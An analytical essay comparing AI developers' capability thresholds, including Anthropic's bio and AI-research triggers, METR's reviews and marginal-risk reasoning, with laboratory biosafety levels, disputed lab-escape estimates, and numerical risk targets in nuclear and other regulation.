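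Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than it had been for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, reports the same judgement, again with some uncertainty.

Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams used the model to produce research reports in two scenarios, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other) thought they could not have finished within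 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these documents in detail, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because the time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, and nobody outside the company can tell whether another doubling would change the decision or whether only the feasibility score matters. He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

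The trigger for AI research looks much more precise. A model meets it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. The other way to meet the trigger is a doubled rate of progress, which the policy illustrates with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, two years' growth happens in one year, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18.

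To count, the rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computers, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expected doublings is useful because benchmark results arrive months after the research that produced them, and a safety decision may be late by then.

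In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the confidential version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

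Under the policy's illustrative figures, a factor of 1.97 means effective compute grows about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No one can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish the two. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly double the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The threshold is in the middle of that range. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same METR report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

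On 9 November Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. The filing does not specify which models, how much acceleration or what dates Anthropic has in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers go faster.

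Having a numerical threshold helped somewhat, because METR could calculate a figure of 1.97 and Cotra could argue that the true figure was higher. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for "significantly help". But even METR, which had seen the private evidence that an outside check requires, could conclude only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

It is also unclear how much crossing the threshold changed. Under version 3.4, a determination that it has been crossed brings Anthropic's own plans into effect and, if a risk report on such models is heavily redacted, requires an outside review. The determination doesn't by itself stop any work. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could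 keep up. The policy permits such a pause but does not make one automatic at this threshold. A pause on releases also does little by itself about models that speed up research inside the company.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Marginal risk is the risk one system adds to a chosen baseline, such as a world with only competitors' systems. The concept appeals to companies deciding whether to release a model. If a rival already offers a model that will help anybody make a weapon, a second model with the same flaw may add very little danger, and its developer would mainly lose customers by withholding it.

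A rule that limits only the risk each release adds does not keep the total from becoming intolerable, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that AI systems together create a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and that every developer follows the rule that a new release may raise the existing risk by no more than 10%. If each release adds the full 10%, then after 25 releases the total will have grown by a factor of 1.1^25, or nearly 11, to about 1 in 920 a year, even though every developer has followed the rule.

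Two companies can also each use the other's expected release to justify their own. Suppose both are about to release equally dangerous models. Either model alone would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, but the second would add almost nothing because an attacker needs only one. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each calculates that its own marginal risk is close to zero. Both release, and the yearly risk rises by the full 1 in 1,000, an increase that neither calculation includes.

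Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, though, each company's risk is unavoidable only from the other's point of view. If Anthropic relies on this kind of argument when the overall risk is high, the policy requires it to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they do not limit the total risk from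 all developers.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had a similar provision. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. This last condition is stronger than a limit on each addition to risk, provided that OpenAI measures overall risk from the same starting point each time.

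Anthropic and OpenAI both use a fixed baseline in some of their capability triggers. For CB-2, Anthropic compares a team's position with what it would be if the best AI models were still those of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold in biology used the tools of 2021 as its baseline. A model that adds little to the dangers of its predecessors can therefore still meet such a trigger. But a fixed baseline in the trigger doesn't help if the developer later uses a moving baseline to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

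### Objections to capability triggers

Capability is only a proxy for harm. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Their capabilities are identical, but the risk from each depends on who uses it and what its safeguards block. Defenders of capability triggers can reply that a trigger only determines when safeguards become necessary, and that whether the safeguards are good enough is a separate judgement. I think that is right, but the hard question is then how to make that judgement, and Anthropic's standard for it is a "strong argument".

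A capability threshold can be a poor proxy for risk. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify them, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. Building a risk model might have exposed the mistake earlier, because the company would have had to connect the ability to an actual harm.

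Triggers also leave out likelihood. A model that could guide people in releasing a pathogen is perhaps a hundred times as dangerous if a thousand people in the world want to release one as it is if ten do, but it crosses the same threshold and calls for the same safeguards in either case. The usual reply is that nobody knows how many such people there are, so a criterion that doesn't need the number is better than one that does. Developers still judge likelihood informally. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its third safety level had to withstand, partly on the grounds that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. This may be true, but it is a claim about probability, and there was no stated limit to compare it with.

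Critics also object that companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them, and the dates give this some support. Anthropic excluded those insiders eight days before it released Opus 4, the first model to need the third safety level. In March 2025 it had added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It later found that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but by then the corresponding threshold required a model to substitute for rare experts, which Mythos 5 could not do. Anthropic might have decided differently under the 2025 wording.

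The trigger for AI research had five wordings in 21 months. The last revision, which took effect on 8 July 2026, clarified that steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of 15 July 2026.

Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved difficult to define. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is no runaway self-improvement. This distinction is sensible, and companies need to be able to correct badly drafted criteria. Anthropic also publishes its changes, and four months after this one it announced that it had met the revised threshold, which it probably would not have done if the change had been meant only to avoid the threshold. But readers can't tell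 from the new wording alone whether a change corrects a mistake or retreats from a commitment. Developers could help by assessing the next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

A more fundamental criticism comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), its researchers Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that anyone who relies on capability tests should have to state and defend their assumptions. These include that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that a dangerous model would pass the proxy tasks, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. The last assumption is needed because a test can establish only a minimum level of ability. Barnett and Thiergart think that many of these assumptions cannot currently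 be justified, and that regulators who rely on such tests should require development to stop when the assumptions are not justified.

Anthropic's own record contains some evidence for this view. In February 2026 the company acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report from that month and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered little evidence of the overall risk, for reasons including the sample size and the framing of the questions.

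A developer can answer MIRI's objection by treating a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule that out, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent and Anthropic did with Opus 4. The developer then doesn't need to be confident that a model is harmless, at least for threats that somebody has thought of. This works well where the next set of safeguards already exists. After a false alarm at CB-1, classifiers block some harmless conversations, which Anthropic accepts.

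Treating doubt about whether a threshold has been crossed as a crossing is much harder to accept at the highest thresholds, where a developer may lack the safeguards that its own recommendations call for and would then have to stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects that course for now. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits on self-improvement instead. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The policy does not specify what finding would lead the company to that belief.

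## Biosafety: containment levels and disputed estimates of laboratory escape

Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the numbered biosafety levels that laboratories have used for about forty years. A biosafety level specifies the rooms, equipment and working practices a laboratory needs before it may handle a given organism. It includes no estimate of how likely the organism is to escape and no limit on how high that likelihood may be. Analysts have sometimes tried to estimate the likelihood, and their results have differed by factors of hundreds or even millions.

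### How a laboratory gets its level

The standard American reference is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish with the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It has four levels, each of which adds to the controls of the one below. In outline:

| Level | Typical agents | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
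| 1 | Microbes not known to make healthy adults ill | Open benches, handwashing, basic training |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard | Restricted access; a ventilated cabinet for any step that may splash or spray |
| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | All open work in cabinets; two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Agents of life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment | Airtight cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply; an isolated zone; filtered exhaust |

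The choice of containment level starts with the agent. Health authorities sort microbes into four risk groups by how much harm they do to people and communities. According to guidance from the University of Illinois, risk groups correlate with containment levels but are not equivalent to them, and a risk assessment determines how closely they match in a given case. The procedure matters a great deal, since a technician who tests a patient's sample may need less protection than one who grows large amounts of the same virus.

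All the judgement about risk goes into deciding which containment level a certain kind of work needs. Once level 3 has been judged enough, an inspector can check whether a laboratory complies without estimating anything. The inspector can watch which way smoke drifts at the door, read the certificate on a filter and look up who attended training.

Fouchier's letter of January 2015, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, describes a stricter version of level 3 at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where he studies how influenza spreads. Staff handle viruses through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, which are kept at low pressure so that any leak draws air inwards. They work in pairs when they handle animals. Electronic monitors track the equipment, and alarms keep people out if it malfunctions. The CDC and the Dutch government each inspect the building, staff and procedures every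 three years.

An outsider can check every item on that list, but none of the checks produces a rate of escape. Training records, for example, show who took the course but not how often those people skip a step when they are tired.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the manual that most other countries use. Earlier editions set out both risk groups and biosafety levels, and many laboratories came to assume that an agent's risk group determined the biosafety level required. In the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020), WHO asks each laboratory to assess its own work case by case and choose controls based on that assessment. Every laboratory must meet core requirements. Some also need "heightened" control measures, depending on their assessment, and a small number need maximum containment.

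WHO used COVID-19 to illustrate why controls should fit the work being done. People ran rapid tests for the virus outside laboratories, while growing it called for heightened controls. A single level for all work with the virus would have been too strict for the tests or too lax for growing it. High containment is also expensive to build and maintain, and a poor country that spends its budget on an unnecessary level 3 suite may have little left for training. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, describes the aim as measures that are locally relevant, proportionate and sustainable, "rather than a prescriptive approach".

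The drawback of local assessment is that compliance is harder to check than under fixed levels, where an inspector compares the room with a list. Two laboratories can do the same work with different equipment and both be right, so the inspector has to decide whether each one's reasoning was sound. The procedure ends when controls have reduced the risks to what WHO calls "acceptable risks", and the laboratory rates likelihood in words such as "possible" or "likely". A laboratory that wants to avoid an expensive control can therefore rate an accident as unlikely, and an inspector who disagrees has no figure to cite. Anthropic made much the same trade-off when it replaced lists of required controls with a "strong argument".

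WHO's approach is probably safer for a competent and honest laboratory, whose staff know their own work in more detail than any list can cover. Fixed levels give better protection when a laboratory is incompetent or dishonest.

### One laboratory in Kansas, two estimates

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site of its National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility. The laboratory would study foot-and-mouth disease, which is highly contagious among livestock, and pathogens that require level 4 containment. Kansas is a hub of the American cattle trade, so Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risk at the site and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

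In its first assessment, in 2010, DHS described the risk of escape as "extremely low" relative to the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else, which it had not estimated. The National Academies' *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks* combines the assessment's own figures for the routes of escape over the building's planned life of 50 years. It reports a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. DHS had not calculated this cumulative risk. Spread evenly, it is about 2.4% a year, which may not look alarming in a table of yearly risks.

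The reviewers did not endorse the 70% estimate and thought the risk could well be higher, partly because the assessment had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which throws virus into the air.

DHS's revised assessment of 2012 put the probability of a release over 50 years at about 0.11%, or 1 in 46,000 a year. That is more than 600 times lower than the earlier estimate, and the true gap is wider because the new figure covers any release, while the old one covered only releases that caused an infection. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) accepted that a more complete building design might explain some of the fall, but attributed much of the rest to questionable assumptions.

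The main dispute was over human error. The revised assessment estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely than everyday operations to release foot-and-mouth virus from the Kansas laboratory. Given its estimate of the total risk, this implies that everyday operations would release the virus about once in a million years. The virus had escaped from a British laboratory in 2007. For at least one route of escape, the Council found little justification for assuming that the Kansas staff would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people in similar facilities.

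The assessment also treated all the events in a chain as independent, which the National Research Council criticized for the same reason that Butler and Finelli had in software. It described its inputs as conservative, though many looked optimistic. Because the method multiplies its inputs, four inputs that are each ten times too low give a result 10,000 times too low. The Council also said that the assessment measured only chance variation and hardly considered epistemic uncertainty.

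The Council thought the assessment overstated the risk from nature and understated the risk from people. The assessment used a measure of ground shaking suited to taller buildings, which inflated the earthquake hazard by a factor of perhaps 20, and it ignored how strong this building would be. The Council concluded that the assessment was an insufficient basis for judging the risk.

The same committee reviewed the building plans, then 65% complete, and found that they were sound and appeared to meet international standards for similar facilities. The Council warned readers not to take its criticism of the risk assessment as criticism of the design. Experienced engineers can judge a wall or an air filter from a drawing, but they could not judge the error rate of staff not yet hired. The Council believed that existing methods could produce a much better risk assessment, though it conceded that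 there were too few comparable laboratories to test the result against experience.

Congress had made the funding conditional on a completed review but had not set a maximum probability of escape. The government later built the laboratory.

### A disagreement of 40 million times

A harder argument at the same time concerned experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. In 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily between mammals or cause worse disease in them. Critics feared that the research would start a pandemic, while supporters thought it would help to predict them.

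Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and roughly calculated the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic. American laboratories registered to handle dangerous agents had reported four infections of workers at level 3 over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, the chance that one such infection would spread around the world ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. A second estimate, based on records from the laboratories of one NIH institute, was 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker per year.

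Fouchier used the same data on infections to estimate that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years. Per laboratory-year, his estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to each of the eight steps in his calculation in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

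| Fouchier's step | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which the record has none | 4 | A record of zero is compatible with a rate well above zero |
| Count people with access: ten in his laboratory, 34 in the average one | 3.4 | People with access spend very different amounts of time inside |
| Allow for airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The figure is arbitrary |
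| Allow for vaccination | 3 | The accident record already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Allow for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The record also includes prompt treatment |
| Assume that a vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely, and only if somebody notices the infection |
| Allow for quarantine | 100 | Also arbitrary, and also useless if nobody notices |
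| Assume that the virus spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what might spread in people |

The first objection is that, by the rule of three, finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years rules out only rates above 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% a year. This upper limit is barely lower than the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace, and it would be higher if it excluded the many laboratory-years at other biosafety levels.

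The most damaging objection is that infections can happen outside the laboratory doing the research. In three incidents at CDC that became public in 2014, staff moved material out of level 3 containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. The people who received it had no reason to take special precautions. Suppose that just one infection in a hundred happens this way, beyond the reach of Fouchier's vaccines, drugs and quarantine. However well those safeguards work in Rotterdam, they and the weaker virus can then reduce the chance of onward spread by a factor of at most 100, compared with the 20,000 that Fouchier claimed.

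Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is not credible as an estimate because he lacked direct evidence for the two factors of 100 used in it. Lipsitch and Inglesby's number is not solid either, because it rests on four infections in laboratories of many kinds, most of them less strict than the one in Rotterdam. They acknowledged that it might be too high, for reasons such as better equipment, or too low, for reasons such as laxer standards in other countries. They also agreed that Fouchier's precautions deserved some credit, but left impartial assessors to decide how much. Fouchier admitted that nobody knew the size of the precautions' benefit and that his factor of ten was an assumption.

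Both sides accepted that the cabinets, the training and the quarantine policy existed, and CDC's inspectors could confirm it. The two sides disagreed about how much these precautions reduced the risk, and another inspection would not have settled that. Accident investigations are of limited help, because according to a review that Lipsitch and Inglesby quote, nobody could identify a direct cause for most laboratory infections.

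There was also disagreement about how small a risk would be acceptable. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, considered 30 laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one infection getting out into the community was 45% on the CDC data and 0.03% on Fouchier's rate of infection. Klotz thought even the lower figure was far too high. If such an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the lower figure would still mean an average of 14 deaths per laboratory per year, and no ethics board would approve a study with that many expected deaths.

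Klotz used only part of Fouchier's calculation, leaving out his figures for onward spread. Including them lowers the expected toll to about one death over the decade across all 30 laboratories. Fouchier preferred to compare the risk with that of natural pandemics, which have occurred about every 30 years, a probability of roughly 3% a year. His estimates imply that laboratories add nothing noticeable to this risk, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's imply that 30 laboratories would add between 0.3 and 3.6 percentage points a year, doubling it at the upper end.

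Both sides had hoped that an official assessment would produce better estimates. NIH commissioned one from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* in 2016. Gryphon judged that the data on human error in biological laboratories were too poor to robustly predict how often accidents would cause infections. Its main results therefore compare a modified strain with the natural one, showing which changes would make an accident worse and by how much.

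This helps identify which experiments need the most scrutiny, but it cannot show that any of them is safe enough, because that also depends on the baseline, as with marginal risk in AI. The most thorough study of the question therefore did little to narrow the disagreement between Fouchier and his critics.

### American policy up to 2026

With no agreed probability, the government made rules for particular kinds of experiment. Guidance in 2017 replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review of research on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days and for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which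 rules applied in the meantime.

The White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason to miss it. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late (United States Government, 2026).

The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might fall into this category can be funded only after an independent body has reviewed it. The policy covers every biological agent, whereas earlier rules concentrated on listed agents or on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. WHO moved in the same direction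 in 2020.

Whether the ban applies to an experiment depends on judgement. An experiment has the "potential" for a bad outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no number, and excludes only outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely. A footnote adds that the benefits of research on treatments and vaccines should count against the possible harm, so reviewers have to weigh the two before they know whether the ban applies.

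Much of the rest of the policy can be checked. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and institutions that do such work need a review panel of at least five qualified members. Each year, the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered "no". After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. An auditor can easily find a missing statement, but would find it much harder to show that a researcher who called an outcome "highly unlikely" was wrong.

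Scientists' reactions were mixed. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who wanted tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would complicate the rules. One of them, Lipsitch, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article reports that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their panels.

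### Where the comparison with AI fails

A laboratory usually knows which organism it will handle and that organism's history of infections, so a committee can choose the containment level before work begins. An AI developer learns what a model can do by training and then testing it, and may still underestimate it. By then the model already exists and could be stolen.

Gain-of-function research is the partial exception, and it has put the level system under more pressure than any other part of biology. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that nobody can know before such an experiment whether existing drugs and vaccines will work against the strain it produces. Fouchier's team tested this after its experiment. The 2026 policy requires researchers to stop at once, and to report within 24 hours, if their work unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research. Their position is closer to an AI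 developer's, although a laboratory can destroy a strain kept in a freezer, while a developer may already be using the model internally before the tests are finished.

Containment also means something different once an AI model is on sale. A level 4 laboratory is meant to let nothing out, whereas a developer releases a model for millions of people to use and relies on safeguards to block only the dangerous uses. Biologists disagreed about the risk of laboratory escape, but they had a record of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years to work from, and AI developers have no comparable record.

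## Numerical probability targets and how they are derived

A probability target sets in advance how high a chance of catastrophe is too high. Nobody had decided this for the laboratory in Kansas, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of escape would not have settled whether to build it. A target is easy to state, but it is much harder to write one that two assessors would apply in the same way, and harder still to justify the number.

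### What a complete target specifies

In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer could release an AI system only if it added no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability that an untrained person makes a pathogen that kills at least 1,000 people. This criterion specifies the harm, its size, the period and the probability, but a developer who wanted to comply would still have several questions.

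Koessler and colleagues looked for general guidance on drafting such limits, found none they considered good, and put together their own from the practice of other industries. One question is which scenarios a limit covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from flying debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of 90. Splitting a harm into categories can loosen a target even if the number stays the same. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies separately to viruses, bacteria and toxins, the developer may add a total risk of 3 in 100,000.

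The period and the unit of activity also matter. Aviation counts flight-hours and nuclear power counts reactor-years. A little over 400 reactors operate worldwide, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would still allow an accident about every 25 years if each reactor only just met it. A limit per AI model has the same weakness, because it doesn't restrict the number of models. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, but a terrorist group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and the resulting deaths would fall outside the period the target covers.

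When a nuclear regulator sets a target, it can count the people within a set distance of the plant. AI companies sell their services everywhere, so their targets may have to cover the whole world.

Under a standard legal test for causation, a system causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Used alone, this test would cover an enormous number of remote effects. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, counting only harm that stems directly from developing, releasing or using the system. This rule would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of workers replaced by the system.

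The target must also specify whether it limits the total risk or only the risk the system adds. Where the danger existed before AI, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk. They want that limit stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The drafter then has to set the baseline for measuring added risk, or developers can excuse their own releases by pointing to their competitors'.

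*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) raises the question of how to treat an uncertain estimate. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and the developer's average estimate is 1 in 100,000 with an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. The system passes if the limit applies to the average but fails if it applies to the upper bound. For catastrophes, where the range is often very wide, this choice may matter more than the limit itself.

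### Three ways to choose the number

Regulators have mostly chosen their numbers by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries or weighing costs against benefits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive compared nuclear risks with those of driving. The comparison gives readers a sense of scale. However, drivers choose to drive and benefit from it themselves, while people who live near a reactor may have had no say in it.

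Copying an existing target seems to be the most common way to set one. Koessler and colleagues think copying may explain why so many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year. If so, the regulators' agreement is weak evidence that the number is right.

Systematic cost-benefit analysis is rare. The best example comes from shipping, where regulators calculated aviation's benefit to society per death and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, since the value of a scientific discovery may never appear in the revenue of the company whose system made it.

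These methods produce very different limits for large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a Sandia National Laboratories survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. Under a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, a probability above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year would therefore be acceptable under the British limit and unacceptable under the Swiss one.

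Some of this gap may reflect scope, since a limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for a whole country's traffic. Attitudes to large accidents also contribute. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths, so for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion. If the limit tightened only in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 10 million.

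*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus among 166 experts questioned in 2024 on how to justify a particular threshold.

### The American nuclear safety goals

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came under pressure to say how safe a reactor had to be. It published trial numerical goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986.

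The goals start as qualitative statements that nuclear power should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, which at the time mainly meant coal.

The NRC then defined "significant" numerically. For an average person who lives within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles (50 in the trial version), the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. In the 1980s, accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the two limits were roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

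Engineers can't easily check a plant against these figures, because deaths depend on the wind, evacuation speed and how many people live nearby. They can more easily calculate how often pumps, valves and power supplies would fail and damage the reactor core. The NRC therefore uses core damage frequency as a stand-in, with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A plant at that limit meets the health objectives as long as core damage gives people within a mile no more than a 1 in 200 chance of prompt death, and people within ten miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer. Those conditions are plausible where a strong containment building surrounds the reactor. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted but very little radiation escaped.

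Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give a second American limit, 1 in a million per reactor-year for a large release of radioactivity, and report that France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one. They say each operator must demonstrate that it meets the American limits. Koessler and colleagues explain that the NRC uses the safety goals themselves more loosely, to judge whether the industry needs new general requirements.

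Unlike most targets for catastrophes, the core damage limit is just high enough to compare with experience. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world has accumulated about 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about 1 in 4,000, or two and a half times the American limit. If every reactor had exactly met the limit, the chance of five or more such accidents would have been about 5%. But one tsunami caused all three accidents at Fukushima, and if they are counted as one event, the chance of three or more events rises to about one in three. The United States alone has had one accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with an expected 0.5 at the limit, which is too little evidence to show whether American reactors meet it.

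The operating record fits the limit on large releases much less well. Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactivity. If large releases occurred at a rate of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of two in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 5,000. The world's reactors as a group have clearly missed that target, although neither plant was American and the Soviet design had no comparable containment building.

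Fukushima also showed that a plant can meet the health objectives, which cover only deaths, and still leave a town uninhabitable. The accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes but killed very few through radiation.

### Feynman and the Space Shuttle

A target can also distort the estimates compared with it. The physicist Richard Feynman found an apparent case of this in 1986, while serving on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. When he asked people at NASA for the probability that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle, working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at about 1 in 100,000.

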